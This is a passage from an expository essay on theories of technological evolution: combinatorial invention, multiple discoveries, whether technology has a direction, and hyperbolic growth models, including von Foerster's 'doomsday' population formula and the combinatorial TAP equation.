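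The researchers noticed the S-curves only after the fact, and the inventors in their study couldn't discuss ideas or divide up the work, which might have made larger groups more or less productive. Still, the result weakens the argument that invention steadily speeds up as the number of possible combinations grows, because inventors spend some of their time waiting for the next key component.

### Two centuries of patents

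US patent records can be used to look for combination outside the computer. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes that could form some 13 billion pairs. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied the codes on patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% by 2010.

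The supply of new codes grew quickly until about 1870 and then slowed sharply, while the number of new combinations kept growing in step with the number of patents. For almost two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused one. Youn and colleagues conclude that, once the stock of technologies is large enough, invention consists almost entirely of combining existing ones.

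The slowdown after 1870 seems odd, given that the following century brought the transistor, the laser and nuclear magnetic resonance. The way the codes work may partly explain it. When the Patent Office creates a code, it also applies it to every older patent that fits, so a code created in the twentieth century can have a nineteenth-century date. Codes also often name functions, and a new phenomenon may simply provide another way to perform an old function. The patent record is therefore better evidence that people combine technologies than that they have almost stopped finding new ones.

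Using patent codes to show that invention is combination is also somewhat circular. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (2026), for example, defines a novel technology as the first appearance of two codes together. This definition is practical for tracking what happens to new pairings, but anyone who uses it has already assumed that novelty comes from combination. Youn and colleagues' figures are more informative, because inventors could have kept producing mostly single-code patents or mostly reusing old combinations, but did neither.

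The patents also show that inventors, unlike Arthur and Polak's program, do not search at random. Random choice among so many possible combinations would almost never repeat one, yet inventors reuse old combinations about 40% of the time. They also often combine closely related technologies. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one broad class of technology. The share fell to around 30% in the decades after the Second World War, but it began to rise around 1970 and has returned to about half. Even the famous patent on recombinant DNA, a basic method of genetic engineering, took 20 of its 24 codes from a single class.

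Unfamiliar combinations are risky. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, who found that patents with more novel combinations received fewer citations on average but varied more, with more failures and some great successes. In science, distant combinations may be a poor route to breakthroughs. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed 41 million papers and found that those combining distant knowledge were less likely to displace earlier work. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, for example, displaced a rival model of the same molecule. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents in which truly new topics came more often from searching within a field than from combining distant ones.

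None of this refutes Arthur, who never said that the parts had to come from far apart, and Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. But if nearly every invention is a combination, calling one a combination doesn't explain why it mattered. The theory describes what inventors have to work with, but not which of the billions of possible pairs they will try or which ones will change anything.

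### Combination and natural selection

Arthur thinks Darwin's theory fails to explain the most important events in the history of technology. Helicopters and mobile phones have improved by variation and selection, as designers tried different versions and the better ones survived. But the jet engine was a new kind of engine that used a different principle from the piston engine, rather than the result of a long series of small changes to it. On his account, combination creates new "species" of technology and Darwinian selection improves them afterwards, whereas in biology most new species arise through small changes and combination is rare.

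Arthur may have underestimated the role of combination in biology. The chemist Peter Schuster edited the journal that published the final version of Arthur and Polak's paper. In the same issue, his article *Untamable Curiosity, Innovation, Discovery, and Bricolage* (Schuster, 2006) argued that nature builds new body plans mainly by combining existing molecules in different ways. Arthur later gave combination a larger place. He said in a talk reported by STIAS (2019), a South African research institute, that the major transitions in evolution "are mostly combinations" and that his theory "doesn't mean Darwin was wrong".

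Schuster draws a different contrast, which seems more robust. Living things hardly ever replace a basic solution once they have it. Human cells still make their proteins with the same machinery as the last common ancestor of all life on earth. Engineers can start again, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. The new device is sometimes simpler than the old one, but much of the complexity moves elsewhere. A candle needs only a simple workshop to make it and a match to light it, while a light bulb needs a factory, a wired house and a power station.

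Lost technologies can also be revived. *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology*, a draft for a book by the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997), gives the example of a Chinese clock, built in 1086, that later generations forgot how to make. In the twentieth century, Joseph Needham and his associates reconstructed it from the original pictures and some guesswork. Mokyr explains that knowledge can survive without the device, while the genes of an extinct species disappear with its last member. Knowledge also changes in response to how well a technique works, whereas an animal's experiences don't rewrite its genes.

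The process therefore fits Lewontin's three conditions only loosely. Arthur and Polak's circuits varied, and later ones contained earlier ones, but success did not reliably pass from parent to offspring because most combinations of useful circuits were useless. Progress accumulated because the program kept a library of the few that worked. Human inventors have such a library in their books, tools and training. In *Spaces of the possible*, Wagner and Rosen (2014) list nine features that biological and technological innovation share, including trial and error, bursts of change and similar innovations with independent origins. However, two processes can share all nine features and still work by different mechanisms.

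### Inventing with foresight

A common objection to any evolutionary theory of technology is that engineers know what they are trying to do. The economist Edith Penrose raised it in 1952, arguing that evolution selects among random mutations while innovation is a conscious effort to change the environment. Arthur's own example of the laser printer illustrates her point. Around 1972, Gary Starkweather of Xerox wanted a computer to print images, and after considering several principles he decided to "paint" them on a copier drum with a laser. He then had to switch the beam on and off and move it very quickly. He used a mirror to move it, but the mirror's facets had to line up, so he found an optical way to correct their alignment. He combined existing parts, but he chose them for a purpose and worked through the problems that his choice created.

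Mokyr replies that foresight is real but limited. Needs and opportunities motivate the search for new techniques, but somebody still has to think of looking, and people often don't know enough to succeed. People also use many things without understanding them. Europeans began taking cinchona bark for malaria in the late seventeenth century without knowing why it worked, and Mokyr thinks the same was true of many or most techniques before about 1850.

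A random process accumulated technology without foresight, so human foresight makes the accumulation easier to explain. But foresight also undermines Arthur's suggestion that radar might never have appeared without radio and a need for radio communication. In a blind search, a step that brings no immediate benefit is lost, which is why the program without a need for full adders never reached a 2-bit adder. People who can see that a step leads to their goal can take it before it is useful. An engineer who wanted the 2-bit adder could have worked out that she needed a full adder first, and built one even though nobody else had any use for it.

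Inventors can rarely see very far ahead. Starkweather could plan a printer made of lasers, mirrors and a copier drum because all of them existed or were within reach. Engineers in 1912 could not have planned one, since nobody had a laser or a computer. Arthur holds that all future technologies will derive from existing ones, but that we can't say exactly how.

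## Does technology follow a set direction?

In Arthur's theory, technology could develop in many directions, because any set of parts can be combined in far more ways than anyone will try. Kevin Kelly thinks the possibilities are much more limited. In *What Technology Wants*, he claims that if history were rerun, roughly the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order, and only their details would differ.

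Kelly also thinks the technium tends to increase thirteen qualities as it grows: efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialisation, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. The historian David Nye, who reviewed the book for American Scientist, found the list arbitrary and doubted that its items go together. Greater complexity may not make anything more efficient, and a technology that spreads everywhere may not make the world more beautiful. The list is also hard to test because it's so long that nearly every new device increases something on it.

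The claim about the order of inventions is easier to check. In *Convergence*, a chapter of the book, Kelly admits that nobody could prove it beyond dispute without a time machine. But he argues that several people often make the same invention independently, and that isolated continents developed technology in a similar sequence.

### The same invention twice

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases, known in sociology as multiples. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

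Some of their entries are less impressive. Archimedes and Simon Stevin appear as joint discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived about 1,800 years apart. Other entries are mistakes that two people made independently. Both Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken thought that the skull consists of modified vertebrae, an idea biologists later rejected. When two people make the same mistake, they probably learned from the same sources.

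Inventors who work at the same time usually have much in common, even if they never meet. Kelly himself points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, concluded from such cases that scientists who work far apart are responding to much the same social and intellectual forces. Multiples are therefore good evidence that people with the same knowledge and problems will often take the same next step, but much weaker evidence that a different history would have led to the same knowledge and problems, because all the inventors on the list belong to one history.

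Kelly's best modern example comes from the Second World War, when research on nuclear reactors was secret. The physicist Spencer Weart found that six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently worked out the "four-factor formula" for calculating whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Secrecy makes copying unlikely, but all six teams had started from nuclear physics published before the war. They also used the formula differently. Four teams treated it as mere theory, while the other two built it into their experiments, and one of those two succeeded in making a bomb.

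Kelly quotes Merton as saying that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate. But in the 1963 paper, Merton adds the condition that enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He also warns that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many people tried and failed. He writes that if funders supported only one or two teams on a hard problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

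### What chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many discoveries had two, three or more independent discoverers. Kelly says Simonton worked with 1,546 cases, but *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's summaries of his own papers, gives 579 such discoveries for the main study, published in 1979. Simonton found that the counts came close to a Poisson distribution, the pattern chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. If people make each possible discovery *m* times on average, the share made exactly *k* times is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!.

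The table compares the counts in the 1979 study with a Poisson distribution whose average is 0.7, scaled to the same total.

| Independent discoverers | Number of multiples | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 452 |
| 3 | 104 | 106 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 3 |

The match is very close, except that there are slightly too many large groups. Kelly takes the match as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, so that an invention would have arrived whoever was working on it. But with an average of 0.7, the same formula implies that about 35% of possible discoveries have only one discoverer and about 50% have none. This is why Simonton concluded that scientific and technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate", which is nearly the opposite of what Kelly uses his work to show.

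The 50% figure is uncertain because nobody can count the discoveries that people failed to make. Computer simulations with quite different assumptions, such as whether news of a success stops other people from trying, produce the same distribution of group sizes but different numbers of missed discoveries. A discovery that one generation misses may also be made by the next. So chance can easily produce the pattern in the table, but we can't infer from the pattern how much of technology was inevitable.

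### How many ideas have a backup

In a 1961 passage that appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person makes them independently, and that those with only one discoverer need a special explanation. Kelly likewise thinks most multiples go unrecorded, because people drop a project when they hear somebody else has finished it.

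A list of examples can't show how common multiples are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that counted both. In structural biology, researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared data bank before publication, which shows when two teams were working on the same protein. That happened with 2.9% of proteins. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, or 0.02%.

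Kelly cites a study that found that in 45% of such disputes, both sides had a working model within six months of each other. But near-simultaneous inventions are the ones that lead to disputes, so the figure is weak evidence of how common they are among inventions in general.

Clancy then estimates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if the person who had it gives it up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. With a 10% chance each year, that falls to 12%. The higher rate is more plausible for ideas that look important in advance, since they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

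Wars have also been a rough test of what happens when researchers lose touch. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the titles of scientific papers on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

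Clancy himself concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is fairly secure but the branches and twigs are not. This is close to Kelly's distinction between outline and detail, except that some ideas turn out to matter enormously when hardly anyone expected them to. Few other people are likely to come up with these ideas if the original inventor doesn't. If one of them arrives decades late, everything that depends on it will be late too.

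### Separate continents

Technology in the Americas is better evidence on whether technology follows a set direction than lists of rival patents, because people there had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than ten thousand years. They domesticated maize while people elsewhere domesticated wheat and rice. Kelly reports a consensus that farming began independently six times. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 cultural innovations that the ancient Mediterranean shared with the high Andes, including slingshots, bronze mirrors with handles, and boats made of bundled reeds.

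Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo use blowguns in the same odd way. They hold the tube with both hands near the mouth and move the far end in small circles, blowing as it passes over the target. A long tube is more accurate but hard to hold steady, and this technique is a good solution anywhere. In cases like this, the laws of physics and the shape of the human body leave few ways to do something well.

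Kelly also tried to measure how similar the sequences were, using the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Of these, 22 also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly found a correlation of 0.93 between the sequences in the three Old World regions, and 0.85 when he added the Americas. He says anything above 0.5 is better than random. But unrelated sequences average zero on an ordinary correlation coefficient, so if he used one, the match is even further from chance than he thought.

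But Troeng's catalogue includes only innovations that appeared in all three Old World regions, so an invention missing from one region couldn't lower the score. Land also connects Africa, Europe and Asia, and the first Americans brought many skills with them. The sequence covers so much time, from stone flakes and fire to pottery and metal, that the overall order could match well even if the order within each period varied widely.

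The order is often fixed because one technology needs another. People can't weave cloth before they have thread, and a recent attempt to computerise every hospital in Ethiopia failed because the hospitals had no reliable electricity. Where there is no such need, the order is less reliable. Kelly says that metalwork always follows pottery, but people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots. He also expected copper telephone lines to follow mobile phones into poor countries, but the number of fixed lines worldwide has fallen since the mid-2000s while mobile phones have kept spreading.

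Nye asks why the Maya, the Aztecs and the Incas all failed to develop the wheel if the sequence of inventions is inevitable. People in ancient Mexico did invent the wheel and put it on small clay animals, but they had no large animals to pull a cart and never used wheels for transport. This suggests that having an idea may be much more predictable than finding a use for it, which depends on what else a society has.

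Even if technology had developed identically on every continent, that wouldn't show that it had only one possible course. Jason Collins (2012), in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, compares possible technologies to a landscape in which better solutions lie higher up. Walkers who start in the same valley and only go uphill may all reach the same peak and miss a higher one, because reaching it would mean going downhill first. Early people on every continent started with the same bodies and similar stone, wood and bone. Collins also points out that some solutions in biology, such as feathers, appeared only once.

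### Skills that disappeared

If technology has a set direction, it shouldn't go backwards for long, but it sometimes has. Bronze Age Greeks kept palace accounts in a script called Linear B. After the palaces fell around 1200 BC, the script disappeared, and Greece had no writing for roughly four centuries. Nye gives the example of Japan, which adopted the gun and then largely gave it up for several centuries, though that was a deliberate choice.

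The most debated case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand inhabitants had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, fish hooks or fishing nets, all of which mainlanders used. Their ancestors had eaten fish and made bone tools, but both practices had disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago.

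In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmania had too few people to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary and *N* is the number of learners. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group needs about 616 learners to keep the skill from declining. For a harder skill with an α of 8, it needs about 1,670. A small population can therefore keep its simple skills while losing its difficult ones.

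Henrich's critics doubt both the model and the facts behind it. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian technology was adequate for the conditions there, and that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on environment than on population size. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the model works only under implausible conditions and conflicts with evidence from archaeology and from living societies. For example, children in many foraging societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best toolmaker in the region. In support of Henrich, a 2010 comparison of ten island societies in Oceania by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But ten is a small sample, and islands differ in more than population.

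Laboratory experiments show that the mechanism can work:

- **Arrowheads and nets.** Maxime Derex and colleagues reported in 2013 that groups of 2 to 16 people had learned to make a virtual arrowhead and fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned and improved on it more often.
- **Knots and image editing.** Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues reported in 2014 on chains of ten "generations" of learners. People who could watch five members of the previous generation got better at editing images, while those who could watch only one did not. When the chain began with experts in tying knots, learners with one model lost the skill faster.
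- **Paper aeroplanes.** Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found no such advantage in 2010, possibly because a paper aeroplane is easy to copy.

These experiments lasted only hours, so they can't show what happened in Tasmania over millennia. The Inuit of north-west Greenland show more clearly that a useful skill can disappear if too few people know it. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows. The Greenlanders relearned these skills from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island about 40 years later. They had evidently still needed the tools, so Read's explanation for Tasmania doesn't work here.

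### What "more advanced" measures

Anyone who calls Tasmania's history a decline assumes that more kinds of tools mean more advanced technology. Read would say that a smaller set of tools can work just as well. The same difficulty arises with any claim that technology has a direction, because the person making it has to say what is increasing.

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) proposes measuring the complexity of everything from galaxies to laptops by energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. He argues that the highest values have risen throughout the 14 billion years since the big bang. The table converts his rounded figures into watts per kilogram.

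| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s | 6.4 |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s | 32 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 20 |
| MacBook laptop | 28 |
| Present-day human society | about 50 |
| Cars | nearly 100 |
| Commercial airliners | about 1,000 |
| Military jets | about 10,000 |

A 70-kilogram person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day uses about 1.7 watts per kilogram. Even ENIAC, a room-sized computer that could do little but arithmetic, used more per kilogram and so scores higher. Chaisson accepts that some machines may now be more complex than the people who built them, but he adds that they aren't necessarily more intelligent and that the scores of engines and aircraft already seem to be levelling off.

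Chaisson's own figures show how little his measure has to do with ability. He gives the iPhone 4 about the same score as a Cray supercomputer, but says the phone was about 100 times faster and 20,000 times cheaper. Nearly all the progress that users cared about did not raise the score. Efficiency can even lower it, since a laptop that does the same work on half the power at the same weight scores half as much. This conflicts with Kelly's list, whose first item is efficiency.

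Chaisson says aircraft score high because flying in three dimensions takes more complex machinery than driving on a road. But a 1,500-watt hair dryer that weighs half a kilogram scores 3,000 watts per kilogram, about three times as much as an airliner, though it only blows hot air. Watts per kilogram measures how intensely a machine uses power. To find out whether a machine is more capable than another machine or a person, we have to choose a task and see which does it better.

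## Is technological progress speeding up?

The American historian Henry Adams also measured progress by energy, but he was interested in how fast progress was happening. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. He had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed that progress had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century, and he tentatively carried a similar rate back to 1400. He thought progress before then had been almost too slow to measure.

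Adams expected the acceleration to continue, and wrote that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". If power had kept doubling every ten years, it would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that world energy use grew roughly tenfold, and better engines can't account for a difference that large. Adams had also considered that growth might stop, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

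The mathematician John von Neumann's famous remark about a "singularity" comes to us second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, and he gives no argument or date. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is about a more concrete problem. The "accelerating industrial revolution" had always had new territory to spread into, but now it was running out of room, which he saw as a limit on safety rather than on technological progress as such.

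### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a formula gives an infinite value. Exponential growth never produces one. Something that doubles every ten years grows by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth rate stays the same, and its value is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is different because each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, infinitely many doublings take a total of 20 years. The table compares the two kinds of growth, both starting from 1.

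| Years | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbolic (infinite after 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart for the first ten years, when the exponential curve is slightly ahead. Nine-tenths of the hyperbolic growth up to year 19.9 happens in the last year, so distinguishing the two requires either a very long record or data from close to the end.

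A single equation covers both cases:

d*N*/d*t* = μ*N*^(1+*z*)

Here *N* is the quantity that grows and μ sets the pace. Dividing by *N* gives a percentage growth rate of μ*N*^*z*. If *z* is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *z* is greater than 0, the rate rises as *N* rises. To find the date of the singularity, we collect the *N* terms on one side and integrate from the starting value *N*₀, which gives:

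*N*₀^(−*z*) − *N*^(−*z*) = *z*μ*t*

As *N* approaches infinity, *N*^(−*z*) approaches zero, so *N* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*z*μ*N*₀^*z*). In the table, *N*₀ and *z* are both 1 and μ is 0.05, which gives 20 years. If *z* were only 0.1 and μ stayed the same, *N* would still become infinite, but after 200 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so if a hyperbola fits the past, something has to change before the date it gives, and the formula can't be used to predict what.

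### Friday the thirteenth

The best-known hyperbola in this subject describes world population. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued, unusually for the time, that a larger human population might grow faster. Animals in a crowded environment compete, so their numbers level off, but people can communicate and form coalitions against nature.

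They fitted this formula to the estimates:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.990

In this formula, *t* is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for two thousand years of history. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches 2026.87, or about 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The paper gives its growth constant as 5.5 × 10^−12, but its own equations give about 4.3 × 10^−12. This error does not affect the formula above.

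Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, so people's descendants would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

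The table compares the formula with the United Nations' current estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it began to fall behind in about 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, has it still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is trivial, because the real population in 1994 was within about 1% of the formula's 5.6 billion.

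But the mechanism had stopped working much earlier. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in the late 1970s and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to below 1% by 2020. While the real rate was above the formula's, the population grew larger than the formula predicted, and this lead did not disappear until the 1990s. The formula therefore looked most accurate about two decades after it had stopped describing how the population was growing.

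The reason was that birth rates fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. In most countries, couples chose to have fewer children as they became richer, women got more schooling and contraception became available. No central authority brought about the global decline, although China's government tried to lower the birth rate within its own borders.

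### People as a source of ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had only sketched how population and technology were connected. The economist Michael Kremer worked out the connection in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using two assumptions. The first is that each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. The second, from Malthus, is that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because any surplus of food soon went to feed additional children.

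Together these assumptions form a loop. If population rises by *k*% for every 1% improvement in technology, and technology improves at a rate of *gN*, then population grows at a rate of *kgN*. Multiplying by *N* gives d*N*/d*t* = *kgN*², which is the general equation above with *z* equal to 1. The simple version of Kremer's model therefore has almost the same form as von Foerster's formula and implies much the same date.

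Kremer found that the growth rate of world population rose with its size from a million years ago until the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment in which rising seas separated several populations, including Tasmania's. On his model, the larger populations should have developed faster. By 1500 there were almost 5 people per square kilometre in the Old World, about 0.4 in the Americas and about 0.03 in mainland Australia. Tasmania ranked below all three in technology, and on nearby Flinders Island everyone had died out. This ranking matches the model's prediction, but it covers only five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

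Kremer knew that better technology no longer led to faster population growth. In a fuller version of his model, people above a certain income have fewer children, so further advances make people richer while population growth slows.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, modeled the value of everything the world produces instead of the number of people, using data that go back about 12,000 years. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of dates on which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods. When he added the depletion of natural resources, output in the model could collapse as well as explode. He noted that the world economy had recently grown more slowly than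 his model predicted.

The long historical record is much less reliable than the curves make it look. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that population figures for ancient times are little better than guesses, and that estimates of output are worse because they usually depend on those figures. He thought the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution was real, but saw little evidence of a smooth acceleration over the thousands of years before it.

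The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a different reading of the record in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which modeled world output as three periods of steady growth. He estimated doubling times of 224,000 years for hunters, 909 years for farmers, and 6.3 years for industry. If growth comes in such steps, it never becomes infinite. But each step made growth more than a hundred times faster, and Hanson suggested that another could bring a doubling time measured in days.

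Hanson called this evidence weak. He had only two transitions to generalise from, and nothing in the pattern requires a third. His doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial era is also an estimate of where growth was heading. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Even in the boom after the Second World War, it grew by about 5% a year. A hyperbola and a series of steps can fit the few uncertain data points from the distant past about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts.

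### Growth by combination

These models get their acceleration from people. In Arthur's theory of combination, it could come from technology itself, because every new device can combine with all the others. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls whatever lies one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible", and he and his colleagues turned the idea into an equation. In the version that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied, it reads:

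*M*(next) = *M*(1 − μ) + Σ α_*i* × C(*M*, *i*)

*M* is the number of things that exist now, and C(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of them. The sum runs from pairs up to all *M* things. Only a share α_*i* of the combinations of *i* things yields something new, and a share μ of existing things disappears at each step.

If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. A lower success rate delays this explosive growth but doesn't prevent it. When only one combination in a hundred works, going from two things to more than ten billion takes 85 steps. When only one in ten thousand works, it takes 7,800 steps, but starting with ten things reduces that to 20 steps. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a continuous-time version in which each additional thing at the start halves the time until the number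 of things becomes infinite.

Disappearances don't prevent the explosion if their rate stays below a critical value. Cortês and colleagues found that this value is 0.5% per step for two initial things and a success rate of 1%. Everything dies out at a loss rate of 1%, but at 0.4999% the explosion still comes, after 686 steps. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) proves that in a version with random events, the number of things always either reaches zero or explodes, and the expected wait is finite.

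Human history seems to follow the same pattern, with little change for a long time and then a sudden rise, and Steel and colleagues offer their model as an explanation. They describe a dozen or so stone tools 2.6 million years ago, perhaps several hundred between 50,000 and 15,000 years ago, and billions of kinds of tools and goods today. In one simulation in Hordijk and Kauffman's *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022), the number of goods grew from ten to 405 by step 190, and to 1,144 six steps later.

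The resemblance isn't strong evidence, because Kremer's loop and Hanson's steps produce much the same shape. The equation is also hard to refute. Cortês and colleagues studied a variant in which single things also give rise to new ones, as when a designer improves an existing product. In this variant, growth is exponential for a long time and gives almost no warning of the explosion, so a smooth record can't rule out a sudden rise later.

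A more basic problem is that the equation leaves out the inventors who have to try the combinations. With 127 things, there are more combinations than everyone alive could test in a billion years, even at a billion a second each. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the limit on growth may be people's ability to turn a growing number of possible ideas into usable ones. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of their equation in which the number of inventors limits invention, but leave it for later work.

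### Patents and the year 2027

The equation for hyperbolic growth can also describe inventions that arise by combining earlier ones. If any two inventions are equally likely to combine, the number of new inventions is proportional to the number of pairs, or roughly to *N*², so *z* is 1. The 2014 preprint *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* compared this prediction with the total number of US patents. A hyperbola fitted to the later part of the series reached infinity in 2027, within months of von Foerster's date.

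The fit depends on the years used. The preprint divides the record since 1835 into three periods and estimates an exponent for each, where 1 means exponential growth and 2 means pairwise combination. The exponent was about 1 during the industrial revolution. For most of the following century it was about 0.5, so patents grew more slowly than exponentially. Only the last period, about thirty years long, points to a singularity.

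The preprint gives two different exponents for that period, 3/2 in a figure caption and about 2 in the text. The fit shows that the text is right, or nearly so. In the fit, the total number of patents is proportional to 1/(2027 − *t*)^0.87. The power in the hyperbolic formula is 1/*z*, so *z* is about 1.15 and the exponent, 1 + *z*, is about 2.15. An exponent of 3/2 would have required a power of 2.

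Later patent counts have not followed the fitted hyperbola. The US patent office issued patent number 10 million in June 2018 and number 12 million in June 2024, an increase of 20%. The total would have nearly tripled if it had followed the curve. The eleventh million took just under three years and the twelfth just over three, so growth was close to linear. Patent counts also depend on the law, fees and the number of examiners, so they would be an imperfect measure of invention even if they had followed the curve.

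The published version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), leaves out the 2027 fit and the exponents, and says that the model is not meant to reproduce the patent series. The remaining result is theoretical and concerns obsolescence. Engineers rarely build on very old inventions, and Solé and colleagues asked whether this could prevent the singularity.

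It depends on how fast old inventions drop out of use:

- **Slow ageing.** Suppose an invention's usefulness as a part falls as a power of the number of newer inventions, 1/(number)^γ. Very old inventions still contribute a little. A singularity then occurs if the average number of inventions combined at a time is greater than 1/(1 − γ). For pairs, this means any γ below one half.
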